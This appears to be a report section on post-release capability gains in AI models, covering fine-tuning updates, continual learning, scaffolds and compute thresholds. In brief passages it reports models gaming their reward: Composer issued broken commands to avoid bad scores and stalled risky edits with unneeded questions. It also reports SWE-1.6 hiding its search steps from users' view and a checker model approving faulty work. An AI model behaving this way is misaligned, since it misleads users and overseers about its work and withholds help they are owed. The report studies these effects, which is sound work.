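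Some developers have reached the later rows of the table. xAI used equal amounts of compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning on Grok 4 in July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025). Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 1.5 from the same pre-trained model as Composer 1, with 20 times as much reinforcement learning, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement. Digital Applied reports that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training the base model. That ratio is far above the 1% that Heim and Koessler gave in 2024 as usual for fine-tuning. Post-training compute can exceed pre-training compute more easily when the base model is small, so Cursor's ratio may not hold for the largest models.

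There is less evidence on GPT-6. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra came from big bets on pre-training as well as on reinforcement learning and alignment. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing for the EU, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Both statements fit Epoch's forecast of a return to larger initial training runs. But the filing gives ranges for the amount of data and no figure for compute, so it can't confirm the forecast or show how OpenAI divided compute between training stages.

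### Updates on an unchanged base

The most detailed public example of an update comes from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated on 12 August 2026, identifies Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. The company developed it from a Grok 4.5 checkpoint through additional post-training and fine-tuning, using data that included anonymised records of work in Cursor. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a table of scores for both versions at the same reasoning-effort setting. SpaceXAI turned off its usual safeguards for the cybersecurity, biology and chemistry tests in the table.

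| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Complete long software tasks | 54.0% | 65.9% | +11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Carry out hard command-line tasks | 15.7% | 26.0% | +10.3 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit known flaws in web applications | 35.2% | 39.8% | +4.6 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known software vulnerabilities | 79.0% | 79.7% | +0.7 |
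| WMDP-Cyber | Answer questions on sensitive cyber knowledge | 83.2% | 90.1% | +6.9 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 65.5% | 67.4% | +1.9 |
| LAB-Bench (practical) | Answer questions on everyday laboratory skills | 71.1% | 80.7% | +9.6 |
| WMDP-Chem | Answer questions on sensitive chemistry knowledge | 87.3% | 85.3% | −2.0 |
| ProtocolQA (open-ended) | Find the main mistake in a laboratory protocol | 87.0% | 79.6% | −7.4 |

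SpaceXAI lists agent tasks for the reinforcement-learning stage in office work, general coding, web development, computer-aided design and the code that runs on AI chips. The list doesn't include hacking, but Grok's score on CVE-Bench rose. SpaceXAI notes that models with strong coding skills also become better at cyber attack and defence unless something holds them back. It describes Grok 4.6's cyber gains as mostly defensive. The flat result on CyberGym supports that description, but the rise on CVE-Bench fits it less well.

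SpaceXAI gives these scores without margins of error, so the changes of one or two points may be due to chance. Scores on the two laboratory tests moved in opposite directions, so an official who repeated only one test would reach the wrong conclusion about the other. The update also changed how often the model complied with attempts to get around its refusals. Grok 4.6's compliance rate fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on one set of attempts but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on another.

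Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of this. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes an intermediate training run, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that was longer than Grok 4.5's and used better data and an improved training recipe. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of everything SpaceXAI did after pre-training.

Cognition's update comes closer to a controlled test. SWE-1.6 uses the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5, and Cognition expanded its infrastructure to allow about 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Baronio and colleagues ran both versions in the same harness with the same instructions, and checked that the training tasks and the test had no projects in common. A checkpoint from the unfinished run scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. They attribute the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning,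 though they had also improved the training data and method.

SWE-1.6 also reasons for longer and takes more turns on hard problems, so part of its higher score may come from having learned to use more inference compute. Epoch AI argues that the harder tasks that reinforcement learning lets models do often need more steps, so the gain requires extra compute each time the model runs. A tester who repeats the original assessment with the original token budget could therefore miss much of the improvement.

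Longer reasoning also had side effects. Cognition's staff saw the model overthink and check its work excessively. It also learned to search files with terminal commands instead of the tools they had provided, because the commands were faster. This let users see less of how it was solving the problem. An update can therefore weaken human oversight of a model while raising its benchmark scores.

### When the developer doesn't disclose the base

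On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT. Its coding product Codex and its ChatGPT Work service kept the earlier versions, under the same names. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the update, calls the two sets of models the July and August versions. OpenAI tested the August models separately and gave them the same risk ratings as before. The document's training section describes the kinds of data OpenAI uses but doesn't explain how the August weights differ from July's.

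Outsiders can't tell whether a release is an update or a new model if the developer keeps its base model secret, even when they can see that scores have risen. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Either more training on the old base model or a new, more efficient one could explain that result. In both cases, users can now do more with the same amount of money.

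Model names are just as unreliable. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and all of its models' gains over 18 months came from post-training. If so, models whose names suggested new generations had more in common than outsiders could tell.

The EU's form for summarising training data has a field for the earlier models that a new model depends on. SpaceXAI used it to describe Grok 4.6 as a fine-tune. OpenAI also filled in the field for GPT-6 Astra, but added that its description of the training data applies to all later releases in the model's life cycle, so a later version may never get an entry of its own.

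### Turning long reasoning into training data

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two ways to use extra inference compute. It can be used on users' tasks after release, or the developer can use it during training to produce examples for the next model to learn from. In the second case, improvements that required extra compute in the old model become part of the new model's weights, so users no longer have to pay for that compute on every task.

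The model in the earlier example solves a kind of programming task on 2% of attempts, at $10 an attempt, so one success costs $500 on average. Its developer could run it many times on thousands of such tasks, keep the solutions that pass the tests and train a successor on them. If the successor succeeds on 20% of attempts at the same price, the average cost per success falls to $50. Ten independent attempts with the successor would give an 89% chance of at least one success, slightly higher than the chance from a hundred attempts with the old model.

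The developer can repeat the process with the successor. Ord compares this to how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 program for the board game Go. DeepMind began with a network that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search program used the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and the network played much better with the search than alone. DeepMind had two copies play 25,000 games against each other using the search, then trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected and the results of the games. The improved network made the search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle.

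Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero could beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games, its rating on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, was 5,185 when it searched ahead through possible moves and 3,055 when it didn't. The best humans are rated in the low 3,000s. The network could therefore play like a professional without search, but training had given it only part of the strength it had with search.

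A language-model version would take a model's final answers after long reasoning and train a successor to produce them with less reasoning or none. Ord cautions that progress might stop early, that each round might need a larger model or too much time, and that the engineering could take years. Most language tasks also lack an exact test of success like winning a game of Go. He suggests that developers could still have a model write, edit and grade many essays and keep only the best, but errors in the grading would pass into the next model.

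Developers now use the basic technique. SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 generate worked examples for Grok 4.6's fine-tuning, at several levels of reasoning effort and in several harnesses, then used other models to check the examples and removed flawed ones. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Neither company reports how much of the improvement came from these data, and neither case amounts to the rapid, repeated cycle that Ord describes.

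If a developer ran several rounds of further training internally, outsiders would see only the model it finally released, and the gap between two public versions could be much larger than their names suggested. The compute is also hard to attribute. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its data, and it is unclear how to count the compute the larger model used to write that data.

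### Training by other companies

People other than the original developer sometimes train a model further. When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can inspect the training data and the result. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can train the model without this check, including people who want to remove its refusals.

Once a model's weights are published, other companies can train it much further. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to its *Composer 2 technical report*, Cursor first continued pre-training on data with a heavy emphasis on code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning in realistic Cursor sessions, with the same tools and harness that customers use. Cursor found that models with a better grounding in code after the first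 stage reliably became better agents after the second.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 that it had used for Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement over Composer 2 to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on one index of coding agents and first on a hard version of SWE-Bench Pro. An assessment of Kimi K2.5 at its release could not have measured what Cursor's training would add, and Moonshot could not control that training once the weights were public.

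Part of Cursor's gain may be specific to its product, because the model was trained with the tools it uses in that product. To find out how much, a tester would have to run both Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.5 in Cursor's harness and in a neutral one.

### Weights that change during use

In all these cases, someone finishes an update before releasing it, so there is a fixed set of weights to test. Under continual learning there would be no fixed set, because the weights would keep changing as people used the model. Saving notes for later sessions is different because it does not change the model's weights.

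Cursor already keeps training its model after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, daily.dev's summary of Cursor's own account, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, turns customers' reactions into scores and retrains the model. It releases a new checkpoint every five hours because this kind of training works best on data generated by the current weights, so records of an older checkpoint's behaviour soon become less useful.

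The measured effects on Composer 1.5 were small. Customers kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These figures measure how well the model suited its users and are weak evidence about dangerous abilities. The model also learned to exploit the scoring. It sometimes issued broken commands to avoid a bad score, and it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Testers of an earlier checkpoint might not have seen either behavior.

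A model updated at Cursor's pace goes through almost five versions a day. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Composer would have changed about 60 times in a period that long. Testers could examine a frozen checkpoint, but customers would be using a later one long before the testers finished.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss small changes that add up. If every checkpoint raised a model's score on a cyber test by 0.1 points, no single comparison would look alarming, but the score would rise by five points after 50 checkpoints, or about ten days. The developer would need to compare each new checkpoint with the last one that received a full assessment, and so would have to keep that checkpoint's weights.

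Cursor's checkpoints are at least separate versions that all customers share. SpaceXAI says that it continuously refines Grok on new data, but does not say how often users receive the refined weights. In the most extreme form of continual learning, each customer's copy would learn from that customer's work, so no two copies would stay the same. A developer could test a sample of copies or the procedure that updates them, but no single set of weights would represent the model that people were using.

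## Scaffolds, tools and data added around the model

Anyone who can send requests to a model can build a scaffold for it. This takes programming skill and some inference compute but no cluster of training chips, so model developers, small companies and individual researchers all build scaffolds.

### What a scaffold does in one run

On its own, a language model takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or load a web page. The scaffold supplies these abilities through a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request, such as to run a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time, turns or tokens.

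Larger scaffolds divide the work among several copies of the model. In an engineering post from March 2026, Anthropic describes one that builds an application from a request of one to four sentences. In one run, the user asked for a program for making retro video games, and a copy acting as planner expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. Before each round, the copy writing the code and the copy checking it agreed on what the finished piece had to do. They listed 27 criteria for the third round. The checker then opened the program in a browser, clicked through it like a user and graded it. A low grade on functionality, design or code quality failed the round, and the coder got a list of faults. The copies left files for one another so that each could continue where another had stopped.

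The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, also attempted the task alone. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* reports that the solo run took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the scaffolded run took six hours and cost $200. The solo run produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the scaffolded run's game was playable, with some rough edges. The engineer who built the scaffold judged the results, and there was only one pair of runs, so the comparison is better evidence of how the scaffold's parts work than of how much they help.

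Models tend to praise their own work, so the engineer had a separate copy do the checking. At first that copy was too lenient as well. It found real faults, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before it worked. A tester with two weeks before a release has little time for this kind of tuning.

### Converting gains into training compute

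Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

To calculate it, a researcher takes a model trained with compute C and measures its score p* with the enhancement added. The researcher also needs a scaling curve f, which gives the score of plain models at each level of training compute. Reading the curve backwards gives the compute a plain model would need to reach p*, and dividing by C gives the gain:

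compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(p*) / C

One of their examples concerns a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many candidate answers to a mathematics problem. Researchers usually trained verifiers on whether the final answer was right. Training one on human judgements of every reasoning step raised the score by about 8 percentage points. With the usual method, about 200 times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If each equal multiplication of compute adds the same number of points, the gain is

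200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The extra training used about 0.001% of the original training compute. That figure doesn't include the time people spent making the 800,000 judgements, which would have been over a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

Davidson and colleagues sorted such techniques into five types and called them all post-training enhancements, although several involve no training. The table gives one example of each type.

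| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | Searching through many attempts at a program, with feedback | More than 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
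| Choosing solutions | Having a verifier pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the study, estimates that some techniques improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, for less than 1% of the training cost. That figure excludes the cost of running the techniques, and the last column shows that some are expensive each time they are used.

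Davidson and colleagues based their estimates entirely on other people's experiments, generally using one paper for each technique. Most of the figures come from cases in which a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. This gives a lower bound on the improvement, but they usually kept the highest result for each benchmark, and the papers may have featured the tests on which a technique did best.

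The estimated gain also depends heavily on which models are compared. The gain of more than 9 for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher, making the gain look smaller. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different family of models, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth gave a meaningless figure because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The tests were also less mathematical, which may explain part of the drop.

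The measure often cannot be applied to scaffolds. If a plain model cannot browse the web or run code, no amount of training compute will let it complete a task that requires them, so no point on the curve matches the scaffolded model's performance. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many scaffolds. They tried to measure one scaffold on a second test and calculated a gain of about 400, but the curve they used had only two points.

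Multiplying the gains from different techniques gives absurd results, such as five tenfold gains matching a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. Some techniques help with different tasks, as a calculator helps with arithmetic and a browser with factual questions, so no single task benefits from both. Others correct the same mistakes, so their gains overlap. The gain from a technique can also vary between tests. In Google's Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, taking a majority vote among many answers raised the estimated gain from a factor of 5 to a factor of 6 on school mathematics problems, but from 67 to 2,400 on a university-level set.

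The developers of the coding system AlphaCode added six techniques one after another, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques account for the whole rise, and the effects of the other four roughly cancelled out. Davidson and colleagues suspect that adding more techniques generally brings diminishing returns, but they found too few studies that measured techniques both separately and together to confirm this.

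### The same model in different scaffolds

Many comparisons now keep the model fixed and change the software around it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites one that ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both a standard scaffold and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* covers a web-browsing test in which Opus 4.6 could write code to filter its tools' output before reading it.

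Two more comparisons use puzzles from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, the system must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemini 3 Pro with and without a refinement loop, in which the software repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and models are scored on how efficiently they play compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares the official scaffold with OpenAI's own set-up.

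| Model | Test | Original scaffold | Changed scaffold | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp (web research) | 45.3% | 61.6% | Not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | From $0.81 to $31 per task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | One-sixth of the output tokens |

The two ARC results have different causes. The refinement loop cost 38 times as much per task, so part of its gain comes from extra inference compute. OpenAI's change made the model cheaper to run. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and turned on context compaction, as in ChatGPT and Codex.

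Managing a model's memory can also raise its coding scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis, who changed only how the scaffold handled a small context window. The number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the change helped three other models too.

Swapping one ordinary coding scaffold for another often makes much less difference. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, according to the paper's conference abstract. A user with a fixed budget could therefore solve far more tasks with one scaffold than another, even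 if both scored the same in a test with a generous budget.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a larger test of three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. One model did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one of the scaffolds, so a scaffold can suit a particular model badly even when the average effect of scaffolds is small. All three scaffolds could run commands and edit files. The test is good evidence that competent general-purpose scaffolds are often interchangeable, but little evidence of what a specialised one could add.

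Other comparisons fall in between. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points to gaps of 20 points or more between leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. These entries come from different organisations, which may have spent different amounts on each task.

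### Gains that outsiders find first

The refinement loop for Gemini 3 Pro came from Poetiq, a small AI company that had no part in training the model. Google's best system on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 45% at $77.16 per task. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq reached 54% at $30.57. Poetiq's system cost less than half as much per task, so extra spending alone cannot explain its higher score.

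Outsiders have also scored well on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's improved set-up scored 38.3% on the public games in July 2026. The same month, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a scaffold called Tycho at 100% on those games, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho lets the model have a builder write a program that simulates the game, test the program against what has happened in the game, and use it to plan. Strands Agents, an open-source project, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 in a general-purpose scaffold.

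Scores on public games can be misleading, because a builder can study the games and put what they learn into the scaffold. ARC Prize found that one earlier scaffold scored 97% in one game and 0% in another with the same model. Chollet and colleagues describe the refinement scaffolds they had seen by January 2026 as specific to one domain. A high score from such a scaffold may be little evidence of what the model could do in other domains, although someone planning misuse may need it to be capable in only one.

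Developers miss these gains partly because they must test many abilities in a short time, while an outside team can spend months on a single task. Outsiders also bring specialist knowledge, and after release they far outnumber the original testers. Goemans and colleagues add that complex scaffolds can become more useful as models improve, so a design that failed with one model may work with a later one. Sometimes the developer has the advantage, as on ARC-AGI-3, where it knew which settings its model needed and the independent testers' scaffold had left them off.

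The same pattern appears in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues note that several outside groups have since built automated systems for finding vulnerabilities. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code to carry out cyberattacks.

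Once someone publishes a scaffold, nobody can take it back. Poetiq released its code under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025) lists little more than Python and access to a model as requirements. The scaffold was also easy to move between models. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 25 December 2025, at under $8 per task, after changes to the prompt and code.

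Others can copy the idea behind a scaffold without its code. ARC Prize describes the winner of its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much as an earlier published scaffold did. If a scaffold depends on a commercial model rather than published weights, the model's developer can still block an account or refuse a request. In both cases, the cost of inference compute for each task still limits use of a copied scaffold.

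### Data and equipment that testers cannot use

Goemans and colleagues describe "asset gain", which depends on resources that neither the developer nor an ordinary outside tester can obtain. Their examples include undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on non-public pathogens, classified weapons protocols and specialised military hardware. A government could put secret documents in a searchable database for the model, or fine-tune the model on them. It could also let the model learn which attacks work by practising on a cyber range that copies a real target more closely than any commercial one.

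Nobody has published a measurement of these gains, and secrecy makes one unlikely. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues for the point that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. That figure is weak evidence for the size of these gains. One of the study's estimates of this size, 1,700, comes from fine-tuning on scientific papers and testing on competition mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues warn that some of their figures for this technique look implausibly high. Another, above 3,900, is based on how much people preferred a model trained to follow instructions.

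Experiments with ordinary data suggest that the gain from secret data could be large or close to zero. Researchers attached a searchable store of text to existing models and fine-tuned them to use it. Davidson and colleagues calculate a compute-equivalent gain of 43 on one set of texts and 8 to 17 on another, but the models barely improved on two others. Secret data would presumably help most where a model lacks a particular fact, and least where it has the facts but cannot carry out the plan.

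Only a few organisations hold such assets, so these gains don't spread as scaffolds do. But they limit what a public assessment can establish. A finding that a model gives little help to someone with an internet connection does not show how much the model would help a military laboratory.

### When newer models no longer need the scaffold

Scaffolds often make up for a particular weakness in a model, and can become unnecessary when a later model doesn't have it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be running out of context window. An engineer at Anthropic worked around this by starting a fresh copy with notes from the old one. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, so he removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into rounds and had the checker inspect the program only at the end.

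Other parts were still useful. Without the planner, Opus 4.6 started coding too soon and built fewer features. The checker wasted money on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still caught faults in harder ones. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a similar finding from four open models, where a planning step made the weaker models more accurate and mainly saved money with the stronger ones.

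A scaffold's lead can disappear quickly, as happened on ARC-AGI-2. IntuitionLabs reports that by March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 83.3% and Gemini 3 Deep Think, in a newer result, 84.6%, both far above Poetiq's 54%. But by then newer systems built around existing models had reached 95.1% and 97.9%. Chollet and colleagues expect developers to build general refinement methods into their commercial systems, while specialised knowledge and checking software continue to produce the best results on particular tasks.

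AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares success rates on software problems for the best outside scaffolds and for the best models in a basic scaffold. The outside scaffolds' advantage peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, even a new generation of models in a basic scaffold did worse than the previous generation in the best scaffold. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

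A scaffold that adds nothing to a new model can still improve the older model it was built for, as long as that model is in use. An old scaffold can also limit a new model by restricting work that the model could organise itself. Reusing the scaffold to keep results comparable can therefore understate the new model's capabilities, as can reusing an old token budget.

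## How far later gains can replace training compute

Critics of compute thresholds argue that gains after release make training compute the wrong thing for a law to count. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A compute threshold works only if training compute predicts what a model can do.
- Users and developers can make a model more capable after its main training run with little or no extra training compute.
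- A model trained below the threshold can therefore match one trained above it, while its developer avoids the extra duties.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if the gains are large enough to close the gap, and the model above the threshold can usually benefit from them too.

### From "break" to "complicate"

Toby Ord put numbers on the argument in his February 2025 essay for Forethought. He suggested a rule of thumb for comparing extra inference compute with extra pre-training, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

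effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ord rounds this up to 10^27 in his example. Such a model would outperform many that exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, even though its own training compute is below that threshold.

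Ord wrote that this threatened to break the whole approach. He expected people to begin with a few important tasks, for which they could afford 100,000 times the usual compute. He also gave a strong reason for doubt, since many techniques stop helping beyond some amount of compute. As evidence that developers were raising this limit, he cited OpenAI's o3, which had used 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini on a set of puzzles. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

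Ord is more cautious in his October 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He keeps the example but says inference scaling "complicates" thresholds, and that governments need not abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute can also use more inference compute, and Ord expects them to remain the most capable. He suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to reason at length, but warns that this would make a clear rule less clear.

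A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning calls the problem "threshold decoupling" and uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights, as its main example. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* puts R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations and notes that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The example shows that a model below the EU threshold can perform as well as a leading one. It is weak evidence that inference compute compensated for less training compute, because o1 also reasons at length before answering. R1 could already reason this way when DeepSeek released it, so a pre-deployment assessment could have measured the ability.

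Caparelli Piochi also reports that small models with extended reasoning can beat models fourteen times larger that run at standard settings. A fairer test of the threshold would let the larger model reason at length too.

Goemans and colleagues discuss "non-model gains" more broadly, that is, improvements that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training. They cite Qwen3-4B, a small open model that matched OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a new method of combining many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Their main concern is that developers cannot anticipate everything others will get a model to do. That concern would remain even if a threshold sorted models perfectly.

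### What a tenfold saving in training costs

How far the argument succeeds depends on how many times more inference compute a model needs to match one trained with ten times as much compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated this factor for Epoch AI in 2023 from five techniques, including repeated sampling and step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce one kind of compute by about a factor of ten. Ruiloba Portilla's summary is that a tenfold cut in training compute requires 10 to 100 times more inference compute.

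Villalobos and Atkinson expected inference compute to replace much more training compute on tasks where answers are easy to check and failure does little harm, such as writing a program to pass automatic tests. On these tasks, a millionfold increase in inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla did a more recent analysis (August 2026) during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Such an agreement would achieve much less if developers could make up for smaller training runs with inference compute. He grouped public benchmark results by estimated training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

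On GPQA-Diamond, a version of the GPQA science test, models trained with about 10^25 operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving a factor of ten in training costs about 10^1.4, or 25 times, in inference. His token counts give a smaller figure:

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4 ≈ 10^1.16

The published token counts support a factor of 14, not 25. A second dataset doesn't explain the difference, because his appendix cites the chart with these counts as the source of the 1.4, and he gives no other calculation. He may have written "14 times" as "1.4 orders of magnitude", which is about 25 times. Ord's rule also gives about 1.4 when inverted (1 / 0.7 = 1.43), so the number would have looked right.

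The table compares the estimates. The last column assumes, unrealistically, that each rate holds across a thousandfold difference in training compute.

| Estimate | Extra inference to save a factor of 10 in training | Extra inference to save a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson's range | 10 to 100 times | 1,000 to 1 million times |
| Ord's rule, inverted | 27 times | 19,000 times |
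| Ruiloba Portilla, stated figure | 25 times | 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 14 times | 3,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, reasoning over long documents | About 10 times | About 1,000 times |

Ruiloba Portilla says his result is consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's, but their range is wide enough to include both 14 and 25. Ord's rule isn't independent support either, because he based it partly on their work.

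The choice between the two rates matters little for a model just below a threshold. To match a model trained with 10^25 operations, one trained with 5 × 10^24 would need 2.2 times as many tokens at one rate and 2.6 times as many at the other. In Ord's thousandfold example, the two token estimates differ by a factor of five.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model performs fewer operations per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many weights for each token. If the smaller model in a pair like this used 14 times as many tokens as the larger one, it would use about 10 times as much inference compute.

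Inference on one task also takes far less compute than a training run, which the exchange rate does not show. A common approximation is two operations per active weight for each token, so gpt-oss-20b performs about 7 × 10^16 operations in a run of 10 million tokens. Training it took about 4.4 × 10^24 fewer operations than training the larger model, enough for some 60 million such runs. Someone with a few valuable tasks therefore needs very little compute to replace training with inference, as long as the smaller model can do the tasks at all. A company with millions of users may use less compute overall if it trains the larger model.

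### Where the exchange stops

Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every period, and also found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. On a chart, the combinations of training and inference compute that reach the same score form a rough L. More of one kind of compute can replace some of the other near the bend, but almost none along either arm. Epoch AI likewise says in *Train once, deploy many* that one can replace the other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

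These findings suggest that paying for more tokens can't make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as capable as one trained with 10^27. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training compute, because models with larger training runs may also have better data and post-training. The training compute figures for most closed models are also estimates.

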